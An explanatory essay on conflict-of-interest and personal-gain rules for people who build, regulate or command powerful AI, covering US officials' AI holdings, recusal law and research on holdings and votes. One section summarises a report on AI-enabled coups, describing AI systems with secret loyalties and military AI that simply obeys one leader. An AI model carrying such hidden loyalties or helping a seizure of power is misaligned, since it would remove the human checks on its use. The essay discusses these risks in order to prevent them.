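# Conflict-of-interest and personal-gain rules for people who control powerful AI systems

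## What a conflict of interest is and who controls powerful AI

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could influence a person's judgement in carrying out a duty to others, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before the court has one, and so does a doctor who takes fees from the maker of a drug she prescribes. Governments, professions and companies have long had rules for such conflicts. These may require the person to step aside, sell the shares or disclose them publicly, or may ban the person from owning them at all.

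The same problem arises with powerful AI systems. These are frontier general-purpose models, and the government or military systems built on them, that give whoever controls them a large economic, political or military advantage. The people who build, buy, regulate and command these systems often own part of the companies behind them or can profit from what they know and decide. Personal gain here means money, shares, gifts, jobs or any other private benefit that someone gets by controlling an AI system or knowing about it.

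### A risk, whether or not anyone does wrong

Under the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, a standard that a group of mostly rich democracies agreed for their own officials, an official has a conflict of interest when private interests "could improperly influence" the performance of official duties. If the interest has in fact compromised the work, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct, abuse of office or, in some cases, corruption. Showing that an official has a conflict therefore requires knowing only the official's job and holdings, while showing misconduct requires knowing what the official did and why.

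The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 study of doctors and drug companies, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest (usually money) will unduly influence a primary one, such as the patient's welfare. People with a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them, but the committee thought this missed the point because outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision instead of the person works little better, since many of those affected lack the knowledge to judge it, and experts may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Both difficulties seem at least as large with AI, because few people outside a company can inspect how it trained a model.

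The OECD distinguishes actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest. An official who owns shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has an actual conflict if she decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, even if all her decisions are sound. If she works on fisheries, her conflict is only potential, but it would become actual if her superiors moved her to export licences. If she handles export licences but sold the shares last month, and an old public filing still lists them, her conflict is apparent, because people may suspect an influence that no longer exists.

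The National Academies' committee objected to that last category because outsiders judge every conflict by appearances, so contrasting "perceived" with "actual" conflicts suggests that nothing is wrong until someone has put their own financial gain first. This objection is weaker against the OECD's definition of an actual conflict, which doesn't require proof that anyone has done so. The committee also objected that if appearance is defined loosely, uninformed suspicion can count as a charge. That objection is harder to answer.

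Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee asked how much the private interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. It also asked what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and who can hold the decision-maker to account. By these tests, the same shares could be a trivial conflict for a clerk who processes invoices and a serious one for the person who decides whether a model is safe to release.

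### Personal and institutional conflicts

In a personal conflict, the interest belongs to the decision-maker or to someone close to them. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, leads the White House effort to build AI infrastructure, and the Interior Department oversees most of the federal land on offer for data centres. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in November 2026 that Burgum's holdings through Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded, included between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies. The estimate came from Save Our Parks, a public-lands campaign group. Burgum had resigned his positions at the firm but kept his financial interests in it. The department said he had met his ethics and disclosure obligations and that it was false to suggest his personal investments drove his decisions.

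Ethics lawyers and professors told ProPublica that the investments appeared acceptable under the criminal conflict statute. But Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, said Burgum should stay away from decisions that benefit an industry he is so heavily invested in. These opinions are compatible because officials are also supposed to avoid the appearance of a conflict under civil ethics rules.

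An institution can have its own conflict of interest. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), which includes the National Academies' chapter, gives the example of a university that tests a drug while owning the patent or shares in the manufacturer. It also treats conflicts from senior officials' private holdings as institutional. Here it is clearer to call those conflicts personal and use "institutional" only when the money goes to the institution itself.

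The US government is now weighing whether to own part of the AI companies it oversees. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint as *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, described talks about stakes in the large AI developers, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the year before. The next month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed news that Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading company. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about a government stake, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. In October President Trump said "I might" when TIME asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).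 By the start of December the president was also musing about a stake in Nvidia, and the government already held equity in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports critics' objection that the government would be both shareholder and regulator, along with the argument that taxpayers deserve a share of the gains. The government might regulate too leniently, because a rule that delays a model could lower the value of the public's shares. A government can also use its powers over a company to obtain the stake. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes Intel board papers, unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, that record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and advice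 to Intel's finance chief that rejection would have consequences. The papers give only one side's account, and the full meeting notes remain under seal.

One person can hold both roles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed placing AI equity in a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Trump then put him in charge of export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The Commerce Department did not comment. This sequence does not show that one task affected the other.

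This may be a conflict of interest even though the money would go to the public, which one proposal would do by paying households a dividend. Governments don't test models or license exports to raise revenue, and officials doing those jobs should not be thinking about a share price. But raising public revenue is arguably a duty of government, so this could instead be what the National Academies' chapter calls a conflict of obligation, a clash between two legitimate duties. Review is the harder problem. Somebody higher up with nothing to gain can usually review an individual's conflict, but the Institute of Medicine pointed out that an institution's leaders may themselves benefit, at least in reputation, from the deal they would have to question. It therefore wanted the governing body to provide oversight. For a federal agency, the nearest equivalents are probably Congress and the courts.

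### Three groups with control

Company executives and directors decide what to train and on what data, when a model is safe enough to release, and who inside the company may use it before release or if it is never released. Much of this happens out of public view. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists some of the smaller choices that developers still make after release: how an assistant behaves, what it remembers, when it intervenes and how hard it works to keep people engaged. Users cannot check whose interests those choices serve because they cannot see the training data or the test procedures. Managers traditionally owe duties of loyalty and care to shareholders. Lange argues that developers owe such duties to users as well, at least where people come to rely on an assistant over months. This is a philosophical argument about what developers ought to do, not a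 description of settled law, but it reveals a conflict that a shareholder's view would miss, between what is good for users and what keeps them coming back.

Directors also choose the chief executive, though people outside the company can sometimes influence that choice. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang in late 2026 and reinstated him within two weeks, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. Trump said on television that he "felt very strongly about it".

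Government officials write the rules, license exports, buy systems for agencies and arrange tests. An executive order in June 2026 told agencies to ask leading developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for cybersecurity tests before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent weighed in heavily beforehand, Semafor reported, and officials then told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to pause similar work while they put the order into effect. A few people can therefore decide both how strict a test is and who runs it. Officials also make export decisions that bring in money for the government. Under a rule of January 2026, a company that wins approval to sell certain AI chips to China must give the US government part of the proceeds, a share that Mint put at an estimated 15–20%. The government therefore has a financial interest in granting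 licences that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

Military users include civilian leaders at the Pentagon, commanders, and the service members who operate AI systems. They choose which systems the armed forces adopt, on what terms, and where to deploy them. The terms can matter as much as the technology. Deccan Herald reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Someone with a stake in a rival supplier would have had a private interest in how that dispute ended, though this report does not suggest that anyone involved had such a stake.

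### Which US rules bind whom

Which rules apply depends on a person's legal status, which only loosely matches their power over AI. Most of the criminal conflict-of-interest provisions apply to an "officer or employee", and the US Code, as published by govinfo, excludes the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges from that term unless a section provides otherwise. It also excludes enlisted personnel. The executive branch's civil standards of conduct, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, cover military officers and special government employees (people appointed to serve at most 130 days in a year, under lighter rules). Only two subparts, both on gifts, apply to the President and Vice President.

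| Person | Criminal conflict provisions | Executive-branch conduct standards | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Only where a section says so | Gift rules only | Public financial disclosure |
| Members of Congress | Only where a section says so | No | Rules of each chamber; the STOCK Act of 2012 on trading and disclosure |
| Political appointees | Yes | Yes | Disclosure; ethics agreements for many senior posts |
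| Special government employees | Yes, some in lighter form | Yes, with some exceptions | Disclosure, often confidential |
| Military officers | Yes | Yes | Military law and regulations |
| Enlisted personnel | No | No | Military law and regulations |
| Company executives | No, unless they also hold a government post | No, with the same exception | Company and securities law; duties to the company and its shareholders |

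Another gap concerns outside contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart A*, which sets out how the executive branch runs its ethics programme, does not count an independent contractor on a personal services contract as an employee. An engineer on such a contract could therefore do much the same work as an official under quite different rules.

### How common the holdings are

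ProPublica's November 2026 analysis found that 380 of Trump's political appointees, or their spouses, held Nvidia stock or had another financial tie to the company. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and more than 240 to Meta. The figures come from a database of disclosure forms that covered more than 1,600 appointees earlier in the year, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Trump Team Financials*. Based on that total, just under a quarter had a tie to Nvidia, though the share is lower if the database has since grown. The three figures cannot be added together because one person may have ties to more than one company.

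The count doesn't measure the size of holdings. Officials report values in such wide bands that an earlier version of ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials* could only place the appointees' combined assets between $19 billion and $48 billion. The count also doesn't distinguish an appointee who licenses chips from one whose work doesn't involve AI, or show whether a holding influenced anyone. Appointees may have since sold some of the shares. Steve Pearce, director of the Bureau of Land Management, disclosed stock in Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet and pledged to sell many of his AI investments. A spokesperson for the agency objected to "conflating lawful disclosure of financial holdings with an actual conflict of interest". Under the definitions above, the spokesperson is right that disclosing a holding doesn't by itself establish an actual conflict, because the official must also have a duty relevant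 to that holding.

Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world, so we would expect almost any group of several hundred prosperous Americans to own its stock. The figures still show that ties to AI companies are common among the people who run the executive branch, so rules designed for the occasional awkward case now have to work for hundreds of people at once.

### The tools

The mildest remedy is recusal, which means staying out of a decision in which one has a private interest, though a written waiver can allow the person to take part anyway. Divestment means selling the interest or giving it up. In a blind trust, the owner keeps the wealth, but an independent manager buys and sells the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds. Bans go further and forbid certain holdings, trades or private businesses from the start. Disclosure takes nothing away from the official and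 relies on other people to read the forms.

Some rules deal more with conduct than with ownership, limiting who may hold two posts at once or move between a company and its regulator, and what people may do for private ends with inside information or an AI system. Inside companies, the corresponding tools are the design of executive pay and controls on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and the people who run it or their other businesses. Overseers with no financial stake in the body they watch, such as trustees, directors or auditors, can check the people bound by these rules. These measures all depend on enforcement, which is weakest at the top because the main criminal statute on financial conflicts exempts the President.

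## How a personal stake could lead to misuse or capture

A financial stake gives people who control AI a reason to favour their own holdings. This may lead to misuse, where someone uses an AI system, or their authority over it, for ends outside their duty, or to capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Misuse can be a single act by one person, while capture usually builds up over many decisions, each of which may look reasonable.

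### A simple model

The following model is only illustrative. It treats the decision-maker as someone who weighs the gain from a biased choice against its expected cost. The biased choice pays when

s × d > p × F + c

Here s is the value of the stake, and d is the proportional rise in that value that the biased choice would cause. p is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty in money. c is the burden on the person of acting wrongly even if nobody finds out, such as guilt or the effort of hiding it.

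Suppose a decision would raise a company's share price by 10%. An official with $15,000 of its shares would gain $1,500, and an official with $1 million would gain $100,000. Assume three invented figures for a biased decision: a 5% chance of detection, a penalty worth $100,000 if detected, and a personal cost of $5,000 either way. The expected cost is then 0.05 × $100,000 + $5,000, or $10,000. This is more than the small holder would gain but only a tenth of what the large holder would gain. An official with $100,000 of shares would break even. To deter the large holder by punishment alone, the government would have to raise the penalty to $1.9 million or the chance of detection to 95%.

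A modest stake in a small company can be a stronger temptation than a large stake in a giant one, because a single decision can raise the small company's value by a much larger percentage. An export licence would probably raise the share price of a company as large as Nvidia by much less than 10%. If the rise were 0.5%, someone with $1 million of its shares would gain only $5,000. But a government contract could triple the value of a start-up, and someone with $50,000 of its shares would then gain $100,000.

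The tools for managing conflicts work on different terms of the model:

| Tool | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | d | The person no longer makes the choice, so cannot use it to raise the value of the stake; a waiver brings the temptation back |
| Divestment | s | The stake falls to zero |
| Blind trust | s, as the owner sees it | The wealth remains, but once the manager has replaced the original assets, the owner can't tell which choices would increase it |
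| Bans on holdings | s | The stake stays at zero from the start |
| Disclosure | p | Outsiders can compare holdings with decisions |
| Limits on double posts and job moves | s | The person loses a salary or job prospect that works like a stake |
| Rules on inside information and private use | F and c | The act carries a penalty and becomes harder to excuse |
| Executive pay design | s and d | Less of an executive's wealth depends on the short-term share price |
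| Related-party controls | d and p | Someone without an interest reviews or approves the deal |
| Disinterested overseers | p | People with nothing to gain look for bias |
| Enforcement | p and F | Detection becomes likelier and penalties more credible |

The model fits deliberate wrongdoing best. Someone who sincerely comes to believe that what is good for their company is good for the country feels no guilt and leaves no evidence of a corrupt motive. The expected penalty (p × F) and the guilt (c) are then both close to zero, so even a small stake could change the decision. Harsher penalties would do little to reduce this bias, but removing the stake or giving the decision to someone else might still help.

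### How this could happen in AI

Softer rules would benefit the most people with a financial stake in AI, because narrowing a testing requirement or relaxing export controls could raise the value of many AI companies at once. An official might gain whichever of those companies they owned shares in. Bias in these decisions is also hard to detect because there is nearly always a respectable case for a lighter rule.

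A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Federal Times' *Thousands of federal officials own stock in regulated companies* (2022), found that more than 2,600 federal officials had disclosed stock in companies that were lobbying their agencies. That was over one in five of the senior employees at the 50 agencies the investigation covered.

Companies may take legislators' stock holdings into account when they lobby. *Study shows expanding conflict-of-interest problem in congress* (2017), a University of Arkansas news release, describes a study in which Ridge and his co-authors compared data on large US companies from 2005 to 2010 with the stock that members of Congress disclosed. Companies lobbied members less intensely when those members owned their stock, presumably because the companies assumed that the members already shared their interests. If that is the reason, a fall in lobbying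 could be a sign of capture. Alternatively, legislators may have been more likely to buy shares in companies they already liked.

Officials who buy AI systems could also favour a supplier in which they have a stake. They could do this without handling its bid, by finding fault with a rival's security or delaying the rival's approval. A rule that barred them only from decisions about the supplier in which they had a stake would not prevent this.

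Executives may have to decide whether to release a model before staff have finished testing it. An early launch can bring in revenue or raise the price at which the company sells new shares, while users and the public bear much of the harm from an accident. Shareholders would also lose money if an accident ruined the company, which is why some people regard a personal stake as a safeguard.

A stake also gives its holder a reason to hide incidents. Suppose an executive with $1 million in shares learns that an AI system has leaked customers' data, and that the news would cut the share price by 10%. By staying silent, the executive avoids a $100,000 loss, at least until the news comes out. In this case, d in the model is the fall in price that silence prevents.

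Someone with sole access to a powerful AI system can benefit from it without owning shares. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar at the AI research institute Forethought, warns that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive use of the most capable models on grounds of security or productivity. Its main concern is that someone could use this access to seize power. But a person with sole use of a system that is exceptionally good at forecasting or strategy could also use it to trade, help a political ally or find legal loopholes for a private business.

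Selling shares would not remove this temptation, so rules on how people use AI would address it better. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers log sensitive uses and check them against each person's official duties. They also want AI in government to serve the public rather than the private or political interests of individuals.

### Evidence that holdings shift decisions

Research on whether holdings influence decisions mostly concerns legislators and banks. In September 2008, with the US financial system close to collapse, Congress considered letting the Treasury spend $700 billion to support it. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, then approved a revised version on 3 October by 263 to 171.

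*The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) compared these votes with members' financial disclosures. About 30% of representatives (126 of 434) had investments in banks, life insurers or similar institutions. The paper estimated that a member with such investments had a 67% chance of voting for the September bill, compared with 41% for a member without them. In October the figures were 73% and 54%. The estimates account for party, ideology, voters' opposition to the bailout, donations from financial companies and several other influences.

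The difficulty is that people who believe in the importance of banks may be more likely both to own bank shares and to vote to rescue banks. Shareholders may also have realised sooner how serious the crisis was. Tahoun and van Lent tried to test these explanations:

- They looked at 56 members who had owned financial shares in earlier years but no longer did in 2008. If belief in banks explained the votes, these members should have leaned towards the bailout too, but they showed no such tendency. This is useful evidence, although some of them may have sold because they had lost faith in banks.
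- They looked at the pension plans of members' spouses, since members could not control the returns. Members whose spouse's plan had lost money were about 23% more likely to support the September bill. Only 84 members disclosed such a plan, however, and the evidence for the October vote was weaker.
- They paired investors with non-investors from the same party who had similar donations and faced similar opposition from voters. The gap in the September vote shrank to about 12 percentage points, less than half the original estimate.
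- They checked seven other bills and found no consistent link between bank investments and votes.

Tahoun and van Lent acknowledge that they still cannot fully separate self-interest from belief or better information. To do so, they would have needed someone to hand out the shares at random.

The sums involved also make it unlikely that deliberate self-interest explains the whole gap. House members' financial investments totalled $23.3 million to $74.5 million, or roughly $185,000 to $590,000 per investor. A 10% change in price would have been worth $18,500 to $59,000 to the average investor. But reversing the September bill's defeat would have taken 12 switched votes, so each member had only a small chance of deciding the outcome, and the expected gain was a small fraction of those sums. Members broke no law by voting this way, but they risked angering voters. It seems more likely that owning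 bank shares influenced how members saw the crisis, or that the members who owned them already differed from those who didn't.

Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, studied five House votes between 1999 and 2008, including the two on the bank bailout. With four research assistants, they coded more than 100,000 holdings from disclosure forms, many of them handwritten. They then compared members who owned no stock in the companies a bill would help with members whose holdings were one standard deviation above the average. The members with stock were more likely to vote yes by:

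- 1.1 percentage points on a 1999 law that allowed the merged Citicorp and Travelers Insurance to stay together
- 5 points in each of the bailout votes
- 8 points on a rescue of US car makers in December 2008.

In the remaining vote, on a law of 2000 that deregulated complex financial contracts, owning shares in big banks made no statistically significant difference.

These results are weaker than they first appear. Peterson and Grose's coefficients and standard errors imply that they used one-sided tests, which count an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. On a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, only the car-maker result would be significant. The bailout results come from the same votes that Tahoun and van Lent studied, so they are not independent confirmation. Peterson and Grose describe their findings as associations, and they cite a 1983 study by Welch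 and Peters that found no direct effect of agricultural holdings on farm votes.

In NC State's *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers*, Peterson proposes that members of Congress move their money from individual stocks into mutual funds or a blind trust. That would address stakes in particular companies but would not remove an interest in the market as a whole. Peterson and Grose found some evidence that members with more of their wealth in shares and funds of any kind were more likely to back the bank bailout. An official with a broad fund could likewise gain from a policy that lifted AI shares in general.

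*The Outer Limits of Bureaucratic Neutrality*, a conference paper by Peterson (2016), came closer to an experiment. The National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that rules on disputes between employers and workers, randomly assigns appeals to panels of three of its five members. Peterson compared members' votes in more than 900 disputes from 2011 to 2014 with how much stock they owned in the employer's industry. Members who owned none had just over a 20% chance of siding with the employer, compared with under 4% for members who owned $1 million of it.

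This may still reflect self-interest. Members must recuse themselves if they own stock in the employer, so those who remain may own stock in its competitors and gain when the employer loses. An official with shares in one AI developer could similarly gain from treating another harshly.

Random assignment stops members from choosing cases that suit them, but members may still differ in ways other than the shares they own. With so few members, one or two people with unusual views could produce much of the pattern. Peterson had also made two opposite predictions, that members would protect industries in which they owned stock or that they would punish competitors, and would have counted either as evidence of self-interest.

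In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested whether owning financial assets changes people's political choices. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election and randomly assigned most of them $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian assets, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. The rest formed a control group. Support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, was 4 to 5 percentage points lower among those assigned assets than in the control group, where it was 36%. Support for left-wing parties, which favoured talks, was 4 to 6 points higher.

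The effect was at least as strong among people who had to sell before election day, so a wish to profit from the result can't explain it. Jha and Shayo think that trading made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. They found that the effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

This is the best evidence here that ownership can change political choices, and the stake was tiny. But the participants were ordinary voters, and the issue was peace rather than the fate of one company. If ownership changes what people believe, selling the shares may not change their minds back. However, the former bank investors in Tahoun and van Lent's study showed no lasting tendency to support the bailout. Holdings seem likely to influence some official decisions, but we can't use these studies to predict how large the effect would be in AI.

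### Power grabs and opportunism

The gravest misuse would be to seize power over a country. In a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do this in an established democracy. Coup leaders today need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that US troops' loyalty to the Constitution makes it very hard for a president to get their help with a coup. Military robots that simply obeyed the president would remove that obstacle. The Forethought report also covers AI systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who alone have access to the strongest capabilities.

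Safeguards against a coup could help even if a leader powerful enough to attempt one might also be able to remove them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that many such people might be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find themselves in a position to succeed. Someone who would never spend years plotting might still be tempted if a loyal workforce of AI systems were already available. Keeping people out of that position could therefore prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get round the safeguards. They offer this argument tentatively, and its strength depends on how many would-be rulers are opportunists.

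Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules that would limit how people may use AI and would spread control over it. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should use several independent providers. Developers should share powerful capabilities with other trusted groups, such as auditors and parts of government, so that no one has them alone. They raise conflicts of interest when they recommend independent auditors, but their main recommendations would not require leaders to sell their shares.

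The argument about opportunism also applies fairly well to divestment rules when the temptation is financial. Most officials with AI shares probably owned them before taking the job and didn't buy them to profit from a later decision. Selling the shares removes a temptation they didn't seek. A determined cheat could still hide a holding or put it in a friend's name, but the rule could be worthwhile without stopping everyone. It would also have drawbacks, such as the loss of some expert staff.

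The argument applies much less well to coups, because these depend on control of AI systems rather than ownership of shares. A general who sells her Nvidia stock still commands her drones, and a chief executive who sells his shares still has access to his company's models, unless he needed the voting rights to keep his job.

Divestment could matter more for the people who are supposed to prevent a coup. The proposed safeguards rely on directors, auditors and legislators to notice a problem and act on it. Someone with $1 million in the company might be slow to believe bad news about it, or reluctant to support restrictions that would lower its value.

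The main objection to relying on financial rules is that money doesn't motivate people who seek power. A $100,000 gain on shares is trivial to someone who wants to rule a country. Penalties may not deter them either, since they would expect to control the courts if they succeeded. Motives can be mixed, though. In one of the Forethought scenarios, a chief executive seizes power after the government tries to break up the company, and that executive could be defending a fortune as well as a position. Still, the objection seems basically right about the most ambitious people.

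Financial rules are better suited to preventing capture and ordinary misuse than to preventing coups, because the gains from capture and misuse are often financial and the job itself may create the temptation. These problems are probably also far more common than attempted coups. An executive who owns no shares could still want sole control of a company's best model, and a financial disclosure would not reveal that to the board. Against coups, the rules would mostly help indirectly, by keeping overseers independent.

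## Stepping aside from decisions, and waivers

An official who recuses themselves keeps their job and shares and gives up only the decisions that could affect those shares. A criminal statute requires most people in the US executive branch to recuse themselves in some cases, and a civil rule about appearances extends recusal to other cases. Under either, a superior can permit them to take part anyway.

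### The criminal statute

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), or section 208, makes it a crime for officials to work on certain government matters in which they have a financial interest. Prosecutors don't have to show that the official decided badly or meant to profit. But each element of the offence has limits. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics programmes across the executive branch, illustrates these limits with examples in its *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009).

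The statute covers executive-branch employees, including special government employees, as well as the directors and staff of Federal Reserve banks. They violate it only if they take part in a matter personally and substantially. Deciding, recommending, investigating and advising can all count, and so can actively supervising a subordinate who does these things. Being in charge of the office is not enough by itself. In one example, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators how many people they can hire, because that is peripheral to the case.

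The work must also concern a particular matter, meaning one focused on specific parties or on a discrete, identifiable class such as one industry. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer does not. By the same reasoning, an application to export Nvidia chips would qualify, and a testing requirement for the few companies that develop frontier models probably would too. A tax break for all business investment would not, even if AI companies gained the most from it.

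A policy can become a particular matter as officials fill in the details. The Office of Government Ethics considers a proposal for broad health-care reform too general to qualify, but a section of the same bill that limits drug prices does qualify because it focuses on drug companies. An official with AI shares might therefore be able to help plan a national technology strategy but have to step aside when the discussion turned to subsidies for chipmakers.

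The matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances. An effect is direct if the causal link is close, which rules out effects that come only through the general economy, and predictable if the possibility of a gain or loss is real rather than speculative. The size of the gain doesn't matter at this stage, and the official's company doesn't have to be a party to the matter. For example, an adviser has an interest in whether a new drug is approved if they own shares in the maker of the only similar medicine. Likewise, an official with shares in one AI supplier might have to stay out of a competitor's security review if the competitor's failure would clearly bring that supplier business.

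The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, or anyone with whom the official is negotiating or has arranged a future job count as the official's own. The same applies to the interests of any organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee. An adviser who remains a general partner in a venture capital firm therefore can't remove the conflict by selling only personal shares. The interests of adult children and friends are not included.

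Under the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), an offender can get a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offence was wilful. The attorney general can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, or the amount the official received or offered for the conduct, if that is greater. Someone with $1 million of shares that rose by 10% would gain $100,000, twice the $50,000 figure, so for large holders most of the deterrent has to come from the criminal penalties.

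### Exemptions for small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics exempts interests that it considers too small or remote to matter. For shares in publicly traded companies, the exemption's limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, spouse and minor children.

| Holding | Kind of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies that are parties | Specific parties, such as a contract | $15,000 |
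| Shares in all affected companies, including those that are not parties | Specific parties | $25,000 |
| Shares in affected companies | A whole industry, such as a new regulation | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |
| Funds that concentrate on one sector | Any | $50,000 across funds in that sector |
| Diversified mutual funds | Any | None |

A rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. An official whose shares rise in value past the limit must step aside, sell the excess or seek a waiver. Officials can also leave a standing order with a broker to sell the excess automatically, which is useful for those with AI stocks because a good month can push their holdings past the limit.

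The exemption for diversified funds is sensible for most purposes, since few officials could do much to raise the value of the whole stock market. It works less well when a handful of AI companies make up a large part of that market. Suppose 8% of a broad fund were in Nvidia. An official with $2 million in the fund would indirectly own $160,000 of Nvidia stock and could still handle the company's export licence. That is more than ten times what she could own directly without having to recuse herself. By contrast, the exemptions for shares don't cover private companies, so even a $1,000 stake in a start-up can disqualify its owner.

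### The rule on appearances

*Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) describes a civil rule that covers ties the criminal statute misses. Officials should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The rule applies when the matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in the official's household, or when one of the parties is a person or organisation close to the official, such as a relative, a business contact, a parent's employer or an organisation the official worked for in the past year.

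Officials who are worried about a tie that is not on the list should apply the same test. For example, a defence official's lifelong best friend might run the company division whose jet engine the official is testing. A reasonable person would probably have doubts. The official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant, which fits the National Academies' view that outsiders can rarely establish a motive.

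Under the appearance rule, an ethics official can authorise someone to take part if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubts about impartiality. The factors include how much discretion the person has, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to find someone else. The authorisation doesn't have to be in writing unless the person asks for that. Waivers of the criminal statute must be in writing, and the White House's *Public Disclosures* page has a section for them. The public may therefore learn less about authorisations than about waivers.

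The rule also has a gap, because its main provisions apply only to matters with specific parties. In one example, a Labor Department employee may keep helping to draft a safety law for all employers with five or more staff, even though the law will cost her husband's company money.

### Doug Burgum and broad policy

Burgum's case, as ProPublica reported it, involves large holdings and very broad policy. The interior secretary met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025. He also signed a memorandum with an Emirati delegation, pledging to work together to deploy AI. The US Geological Survey found at least 91.3 million acres of his department's land that could host data centres.

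The ethics lawyers and professors who thought Burgum's investments acceptable under section 208 were probably thinking of two of its elements. A national drive to build data centres affects power companies, builders, landowners and nearly everyone who uses computers, so it may be too broad to be a particular matter. Even if it is narrow enough, its link to his wealth is indirect and uncertain, because more data centres might make computing cheaper, which might then help the AI companies in his firm's portfolio.

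Approving a permit, however, could break the criminal law if the applicant were a company in which he had a substantial investment. The Bureau of Land Management, part of his department, is reviewing applications for about 15 data centres. ProPublica did not report that he had approved a permit for such a company.

Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, told ProPublica that under civil ethics rules, officials are not supposed to work on anything that would create the appearance of a conflict. She said this would include Burgum's support for data centres on federal land. Painter said that in the Bush administration the answer would have been "he has to recuse". The department denied that Burgum's investments drove his decisions and said his mission "requires engagement with industry leaders, stakeholders, and international partners".

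Brown's reading is easier to defend as a principle than under the detailed text of the appearance rule. The rule's catch-all provision covers other circumstances that raise doubts, but it still refers to taking part in a particular matter. For the broadest parts of Burgum's work, the objection may therefore have to rest on officials' more general duty to avoid the appearance of breaking ethics rules. Even when the appearance rule doesn't apply, supervisors can withhold work from someone to address appearances, according to a note to the current regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. Because a cabinet secretary's supervisor is the President, that would be a political decision in Burgum's case.

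### Waivers and David Sacks

Section 208 allows two kinds of individual waiver. For any employee, the official who appointed them can decide in writing and in advance, after the employee fully discloses the interest, that it is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the employee's services. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the official can instead certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered waivers for its advisers, it looked at the type of interest, who held it and its value, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*.

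David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days a year. He remained a general partner of Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, so the firm's holdings counted as his under section 208. Unless he sold his own stakes and either left the firm or had it sell its holdings, he had to recuse himself from many matters or get a waiver. The White House gave him two waivers in 2025.

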